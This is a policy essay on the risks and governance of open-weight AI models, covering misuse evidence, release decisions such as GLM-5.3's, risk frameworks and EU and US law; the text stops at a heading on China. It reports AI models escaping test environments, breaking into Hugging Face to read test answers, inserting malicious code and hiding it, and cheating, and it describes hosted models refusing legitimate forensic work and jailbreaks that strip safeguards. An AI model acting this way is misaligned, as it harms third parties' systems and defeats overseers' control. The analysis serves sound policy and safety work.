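Companies that run closed models publish much of what is known about attackers' use of AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments to the "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The report draws partly on activity Google observed in Gemini, its own closed model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a North Korean group used Gemini to profile valuable targets. An Iranian group used generative AI to research potential business partners and find a credible pretext for contacting them.

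Google disables the accounts it connects to such groups. It has also examined Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as having an independent model but which relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Investigators therefore can't assume that an attacker is using an open model just because a seller advertises an unrestricted model.

Lawfare describes an attacker with little apparent skill who gave vague instructions to two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let them do much of the technical work. The article argues that such a person could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own machine. This is plausible given how quickly open models have caught up in tests, but it is a judgement about Qwen's capabilities, not a report of an attack.

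No one knows how often attackers and fraudsters use open models. Someone who receives a fraudulent email or hears a cloned voice can't tell which model produced it. To identify a privately run model, investigators need other evidence, such as a copy on a seized computer.

There is even less evidence on biological weapons. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that such a model will respond, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have used it.

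Nobody knows how many people have asked a private copy of an open model for this kind of help, or whether any of them went further. The police might learn of an attempt only if the person made a mistake or told someone, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Closed models that acted outside their limits

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. In one, in July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models were looking for information that would help them pass, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they reached one of Hugging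 Face's databases and read the test answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an intruder obtained several credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site, which matters because many people download weights there.

MacCarthy lists other cases:

- The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and then to cover its tracks.
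- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because an outside testing firm had set up the system incorrectly. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model.
- The open model Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

These cases don't establish that closed models are more likely to misbehave. Closed-model developers have the most capable systems and test them intensively, sometimes with safeguards off, so they have more chances to see such behaviour. MacCarthy uses the incidents to argue that open models need the same safety reviews as closed ones, since they can fail in the same way.

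### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. Its security team first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable.

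The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials and attack data from leaving the company.

The case quickly became part of the policy debate. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who wrote that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. But Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals,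 repeated this advice and added that a procedure for requesting an exception does not replace having a model that already works.

The case is good evidence that open weights can help a defender when hosted models refuse. A less restricted hosted service for vetted security teams would have solved only part of the problem, because using it would still have sent the stolen credentials outside Hugging Face's own machines.

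The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that an open model can help investigate an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that openness favours defenders overall, because the attacking models were closed and the open model did not prevent the break-in. According to noze, Hugging Face's systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time because the system had given them too low a priority.

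Few victims have Hugging Face's engineers or hardware. A reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked whether a smaller model would help organisations without a large server. The company also has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, though it described the refusals in enough detail for the providers to dispute them. Most importantly, this is one success, and nobody has counted the defenders who found an open model inadequate or who got the help they needed from a closed one.

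### Misuse that nobody sees

Differences in monitoring can distort the number of known misuse cases. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a closed model, and its developer detects 300 of them and publishes the cases. Another 3,000 attackers use open models on their own machines, and investigators identify the model in 1% of those attacks, or 30 cases. The closed model would have ten times as many known cases, although three times as many attackers used open models.

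A small number of recorded cases could mean that few attackers use open models or that investigators identify few of those who do. There is no way to tell which without knowing the detection rate. Developers of closed models also miss some abuse, because they find only what they recognise, and they decide when to publish what they find.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in but did not know whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model, even with thousands of recorded actions to study. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. If the attacker had privately run an open model, no developer could have made that identification.

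Some kinds of harm are also easier to observe than others. Image abuse is well documented partly because people post the results and share variants on public sites. Hackers have reason to hide their tools, so the larger number of image abuse reports doesn't show that open models contribute little to hacking. Even the image counts are incomplete, because the Internet Watch Foundation can't see models on offline computers or files that offenders exchange through encrypted networks.

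### Reporting that would help

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. Hosting platforms could regularly publish how many abusive variants they remove, how often people had downloaded them, how long removal took and how many reappeared. Civitai has published some of this information. Hawkins and colleagues cite its statement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models tailored to child abuse images and was removing another five to ten models a month.

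Platforms have had difficulty checking whether someone has fine-tuned an image model on abuse material, because producing a test image could itself be illegal. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to do this without generating anything. If it works reliably on a large scale, platforms could search for these models instead of waiting for complaints.

Developers could report more as well. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open video models and found that none of the developers mentioned testing for sexual content after fine-tuning. When the researchers wrote to all ten, only one replied, briefly. Without such information, outsiders can't tell which precautions have worked.

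A useful report on an attack would name the model and version if investigators know them, say whether the model ran on a private machine or a hosting service, and explain how investigators found out. If the model is unknown, the report should say so, as Hugging Face did, because leaving those cases out makes closed models look more common in attacks than they are. Companies that host open models for customers could also publish the abuse they detect, as Google does for Gemini. Hotlines could state how much time analysts spent searching each kind of site, which would help readers tell whether abuse had risen or analysts had just searched more.

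Police forces could provide some evidence of private use, which would otherwise stay hidden, by recording which models they find on computers seized in fraud, hacking and abuse cases. The sample would include only people who were caught, but unlike the developers' reports, it would cover open and closed models in the same way. Defenders could also record when a hosted model refused legitimate work and whether an open one then did it, so that future arguments about safeguards need not depend on a single break-in.

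## How developers decide whether to release weights

Most evidence of misuse appears only after a release, so developers have to decide without it. They also have no common standard to follow. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to open.

### GPT-2 and Llama

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Three larger versions followed, ending with the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.

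OpenAI hoped its experiment with staged release would help developers of more powerful models. At each step, it released a weaker model and could see how people used it before publishing a stronger one. But it could easily have missed misuse because it could not monitor the copies. The company published no other open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, which it had postponed for extra safety tests.

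Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023 and became the best-known American advocate of open weights. Özcan and colleagues describe its stance as ideological, but they also list commercial reasons to publish. Making an AI capability cheap encourages other companies to build on it and can raise demand for the developer's other products. When Meta published Llama 4 in 2025, it did not release an assessment of the model against its own safety framework, and the framework did not require Meta to.

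In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta kept its 2026 Muse models closed and sold access to them, but it has continued to publish other models, so it is deciding model by model. A company may keep a model closed because the model is dangerous or because the company can charge for access, and outsiders cannot tell which from the decision alone.

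### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

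The concern was GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which "developed faster than we expected", according to Z.ai's model card. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained for part of its hacking ability by letting the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's skill at exploiting flaws grew more than its designers had intended.

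Z.ai published these results, with Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) names Tsinghua University, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the organisations that tested it with Z.ai. They confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

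Z.ai also said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train it to refuse malicious tasks, and limit its most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Subscribers could use the model on Z.ai's own service before the company released the weights. Z.ai published them in late August, roughly on schedule.

### What two weeks could achieve

A delay has option value only if the developer might act on what it learns. Z.ai said at the start roughly when it would publish. Its model card names no test result that would have stopped the release, and it reports hacking scores but no safety results. So outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai spent the two weeks deciding whether to release the model or just preparing for a release it had already settled on.

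Z.ai could have used the time to strengthen the refusal training, the only one of its new safeguards that comes with the weights. If it did, the improvement was not enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published the work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks on it.

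They also made an "abliterated" version by altering the weights to suppress refusals. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this version could still do most of its normal tasks.

The delay also gave defenders time to repair software. Two weeks is short for this, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But the partners must have started earlier, because Z.ai had the count of flaws ready on the day of the announcement. The reported totals don't show how many of the flaws found were fixed. Their severity is also unclear, because Axios says more than 1,000 were critical or high, while the Chinese report calls them medium-to-high.

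Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. According to Kumari, Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, the best open model in July, had not produced a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in the British and American governments' test. Defenders therefore had more than four months between Mythos Preview and an open model with similar results, and Z.ai's delay accounted for only the last two weeks.

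Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have tools as good as those of large companies, and it offered to scan selected projects for flaws. Z.ai can run the model itself, so it doesn't need to publish the weights to do this. The stronger reason to publish is that some defenders can't send their data to another company, or find that a hosted model refuses to help, as Hugging Face did in July.

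OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking. The two companies can keep this restriction for as long as the danger lasts, whereas Z.ai's restriction ended when it published the weights.

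### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a more general method, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It applies only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the most advanced models. They ask the developer to consider four things together:

- The deployment environment is where people will run the model and who oversees them. A developer that publishes weights has to allow for almost any setting.
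- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including honest users who weaken the safeguards by accident. Attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to groups with resources like the developer's own.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards, after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

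A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula for this and leave the overall judgement to the developer.

Developers set lower thresholds for open models partly because only a closed model's developer can filter requests and close accounts. An open model also reaches every kind of attacker at once. Unskilled attackers benefit from skilled ones, who can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered copy for anyone to use.

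Suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 10, and society can cope with attackers who have a model at level 6. A closed model that scores 8 may be acceptable if its safeguards limit attackers to level 5. An open model that scores 6 on release is not acceptable if fine-tuning can raise it to 7. The open model therefore reaches the same limit at a lower initial score. Concordia AI and Z.ai would allow the limit for open models to rise later if defenders used them to build better protection.

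The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access or a hosted service |
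| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in an area such as hacking or biology | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Vetted access and hosting reduce risk only while they are in place, but the acceptable measures also include staged release, which may end with publication. If a model's risk is tolerable only because of the restrictions, publishing the weights later removes the reason for tolerating it. To be consistent, the developer should publish only after new evidence or better defences have moved the model into the green zone.

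### GLM-5.3 under the framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it a zone. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's post of 14 August, which was published before the weights and so could only describe a plan.

| Dimension | Public evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
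| Deployment environment | Anyone can download the model, and Hugging Face's page has shown 410,074 downloads in a month | Who runs the copies, and for what |
| Threat source | Simple techniques get past the safeguards, so an attacker need not be able to fine-tune | Which attackers Z.ai considered before release |
| Enabling capability | GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in Anthropic's test | Z.ai's own results after fine-tuning for misuse, and any results for biology |
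| Societal resilience | Testers reported thousands of flaws, and defenders can run the model too | How many flaws software makers fixed before the weights came out |

The public evidence does not support a green rating, which requires the risk to be acceptable even without safeguards. Without them, GLM-5.3 can do much of what led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find new flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Supporters of the release could object that ExploitBench uses known flaws, which careful users have already patched, but that objection does not apply to the browser attack.

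Yellow fits the evidence better. If GLM-5.3 is yellow, Z.ai should have continued to restrict it. To rule out red, outsiders would need results from testing the model against the red lines, which Concordia AI set out in an earlier document with Shanghai AI Lab. If the model were red, the only measures left under the framework would be those taken by others, such as software repairs and action by hosting platforms.

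Concordia AI and Z.ai say developers need to run worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning before an open release. They also want developers to test again whenever they change how they further train a finished model, since GLM-5.3 gained its new abilities through such a change. Z.ai may have run both sets of tests privately. If so, it could publish a summary that answers several of the questions in the table without revealing how to carry out an attack.

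The framework does not specify whose resilience should count in the fourth dimension, and more evidence would not solve this problem. Concordia AI and Z.ai say that a model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how resilient each is, but people everywhere can download the same weights. A developer that judges by a country with good cyber defences exposes hospitals in countries without them to attack, while one that judges by the least prepared country might never publish an advanced model.

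### Access by tiers

Özcan and colleagues also propose deciding access by risk, but they want safety institutes such as Britain's to develop the thresholds and test methods. Most models would remain open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could use such a model in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

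The sandbox is the only one of these two restricted options that prevents a leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model. But it rules out some research, and somebody has to pay to run it. Özcan and colleagues accept that cost and suggest that developers put some of their effort into helping people use existing open models instead of always publishing more powerful ones.

Under this proposal, GLM-5.3 could have stayed restricted to security partners and verified researchers until an institute found it safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues do not specify what score a model would need for an institute to decide that. They consider formal international standards ideal but too slow to develop for AI, so they want the institutes to agree on interim standards.

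### Describing the attacker

Any threshold depends on who the developer imagines will use the model. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that many described attackers vaguely or not at all. For example, OpenAI mentions "professional hackers", while the start-up Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, Nvidia and xAI describe no attackers in the areas Zhang studied. Major developers of open models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing comparable.

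Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe each attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to more than $10 million, and Zhang based them partly on the cost of past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

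| Attribute | Radicalised microbiology graduate | Criminal hacking group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Some specific expertise | Basic concepts |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |
| What to test | Help with planning, using participants who are already experts | Help with unfamiliar targets, over several sessions |

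A vague label such as "moderately capable" would fit both attackers but would not help a tester decide what to do. The profiles also affect how many attempts the model should get at each task. Five might suit an attacker in a hurry, while 100 would be more realistic for a patient, well-funded group.

The levels can be hard to apply. Zhang rates the graduate at the second level of AI skill, which means running one's own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer products. Testers would let this attacker run a modified open model if they followed the rating, but not if they followed the description. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer has to choose a few profiles and could overlook the one that matters.

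Anthropic's tests show how profiles could help with GLM-5.3. The company's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. Both the cost and the time fall into Zhang's lowest levels. But the test doesn't establish how much the researchers' knowledge contributed, so a developer can't tell from it whether a novice could do the same.

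### Who checks the developer's judgement

None of these methods stops a developer from evaluating its own work. Z.ai chose its security partners, decided how long they had and judged the result. It then helped write the framework that presents the release as good practice. OpenAI also set its own tests for gpt-oss and published them in unusual detail. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

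Outside testers can work quickly enough to inform a release, as the British and American institutes did with their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. A fuller review takes longer. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3, which it called the most capable open model for hacking, on 17 September, 34 days after the model was announced and about three weeks after the weights became public.

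On 30 October, Pogorelec (2026) described tests of GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model carried out some multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

A two-week delay therefore leaves time for a quick outside check but not a full one. The testers would also need to fine-tune the model, which ordinary customer access may not allow. They would need the trust of the developer and other countries, but CAISI is an American agency, Z.ai is Chinese, and Anthropic sells a competing product. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes in several countries coordinate their tests, though the institutes have different priorities.

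Outside review also needs a threshold for withholding weights. Moonshot learned from the July assessment of Kimi K3 how well the model could hack, but there was no agreed rule for what score would be too high to release the weights. A shared threshold would make it harder for one company to release the kind of model another withholds. It would work only if outsiders checked the results, because developers could otherwise stay under it by testing lightly and reporting low scores.

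Developers could adopt these proposals without waiting for an international agreement. Before testing, a company could name the attackers it is concerned about, state which results would stop the release and give outside testers a copy they can fine-tune. It would set a publication date only after the testers had reported. Judging by CAISI's record, this might take three to five weeks instead of two. A competitor could still publish a similar model in the meantime, because the proposals don't bind companies that reject them.

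## Legal duties in the EU, US states and China

A law can bind companies that reject voluntary proposals. Lawmakers have to decide which companies to bind, what triggers their duties, and whether companies that publish a model's weights should have lighter duties. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its capability.

| Law | Who is bound | Trigger | What openness exempts | Closest principle |
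|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Whoever first supplies the model in the EU under its own name | About 10²³ operations | Three of five duties | Openness has public value |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | The same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Nothing | Test open and closed models alike |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer, including for many modified copies | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Nothing | Take more care over irreversible steps |
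| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (both 2025) | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 10²⁶ operations | Nothing | Scale burdens to capability |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Offering a service | Nothing, but publishing weights is not in itself a service | Put duties on whoever can carry them out |

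### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. A model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act's duties fall on the model's "provider", even if the provider gives the model away or is based outside the EU. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explains in its guidelines on the Act that when a developer uploads a model to someone else's site, the developer is the provider, not the site.

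The duties come from the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the amended law, and from the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
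| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. Weights reveal little about training data, so the two duties that concern data still apply. These duties address a gap that the 2025 transparency index found at DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. The reasoning is less convincing for the technical documentation, which covers how the developer trained and tested the model, because a download does not contain that information either.

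The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by citing its safeguards. That rule suits open models because users can remove their refusal training.

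The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses 39 billion parameters at each step, like GLM-5.3, would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. It would fall below the threshold even if it were very good at hacking. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, but only after noticing the danger.

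Some of the extra duties are hard to apply to published weights. Protecting a model from theft matters before release but achieves little afterwards, and the developer learns of an incident only if someone reports it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models. Özcan and colleagues report that it instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

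### Which licences qualify

The European Commission treats an open-weight model as open source under the Act only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A developer may ask for credit, require others to share modified versions on similar terms, or verify users' identities for security. The developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users.

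Kimi K3's licence therefore appears to fail, because companies that sell inference need a commercial agreement. GLM-5.3's licence probably fails too, since it requires a security review of some companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions only if they rest on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users, whereas Z.ai selects companies by revenue and sets the scope of the review itself.

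The developer also must not make money from access to the model. It can sell optional support or a premium version, but it can't offer the model only through a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. Failing these conditions doesn't make publication illegal, but it gives the developer the same documentation duties as the developer of a closed model.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

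### A firm fine-tunes a large open model

Suppose a Dutch company downloads an open model to build a customer-service chatbot. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. That training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of its own transcripts, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

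Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as many operations as the original training, a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ operations in this case. The Dutch company used less than one six-thousandth of that and would have to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The original developer therefore remains the model's provider.

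Above the threshold, the company would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and take on all the related duties. If the original model had no systemic risk, the company would only have to document its changes and the data it added.

A company that doesn't know how much computing the original model took, and can't estimate it, has to use a substitute limit, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the ordinary limit would be 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the substitute. An exempt open-source developer does not have to document how much computing it used, so European companies have a reason to prefer developers who publish the figure anyway.

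The Dutch company still has duties for the product it sells. Its chatbot has to tell customers they are dealing with a machine. If the company sold a version for screening job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems would also apply, but the EU has postponed those to December 2027.

The original developer's licence can also affect who counts as the model's provider. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use there, and the Dutch company puts the model into its European product anyway, the Commission would treat the Dutch company as the provider. The company would then have to summarise training data it has probably never seen.

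The one-third test works for this company but poorly for someone who removes a model's safeguards. Removing safeguards takes so little computing that this person would almost never count as a provider under the test. The Commission could instead apply its broader standard, a significant change in systemic risk, but someone who removes safeguards for criminal purposes is unlikely to report doing so.

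The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such extensive retraining. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of less extensive retraining, which is a good legal argument for worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Enforcement and the new ban

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open model, a recall could end official distribution in the EU but would not remove the copies people already have.

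The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions because they had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks. Open-source developers are not exempt from publishing these summaries. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

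In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged those leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced and that the Commission's requests are followed by measures ranging from tests to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to verify what providers report about their computing and test results. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

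An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules but added a ban that took effect on 2 December. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers must consider how users might get around a safeguard "without significant technical modification". An easily deleted filter like Stable Diffusion's might well be inadequate. If people defeat the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the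 system. The preamble gives open-source releases as an example.

This fits the evidence on misuse better than a threshold based on training operations, because people have made such images with fairly small models. However, the ban applies to AI systems, so its effect on model weights shared without software to run them is less certain.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down, and would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable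 risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

Open developers at first feared that they would have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had it amended so that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. But the amendment kept the duties concerning derivatives, which included unmodified copies and versions that someone else had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations or for less than $10 million.

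For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the EU's one-third test transfers responsibility to the modifier at nearly the same point, about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Open developers worried about how much responsibility the original developer would keep for modifications below that point. The developer would have had to anticipate what thousands of strangers might do with the model, and the state's attorney general might have sued if it judged wrongly. A cautious company could avoid that risk by keeping the weights private.

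Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford to test what others might turn the model into. The bill also included a version of the marginal-risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His veto left open whether an original developer should be responsible for models derived from its own.

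A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires developers to disclose information. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Any developer of a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

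SB 53 treats publishing weights as deploying a model, so open developers must meet the same requirements as closed ones. They can comply because the law does not require them to control copies or answer for derivatives. It also sets no level of risk at which they must withhold a model, so a company could lawfully publish dangerous weights if it described the risks honestly and followed its own plan.

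The threshold also leaves out many open models. The GLM-sized model in the earlier example would need about 14 times as much training to reach it, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since passed its own law. Federal law could pre-empt all three states' laws.

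### China

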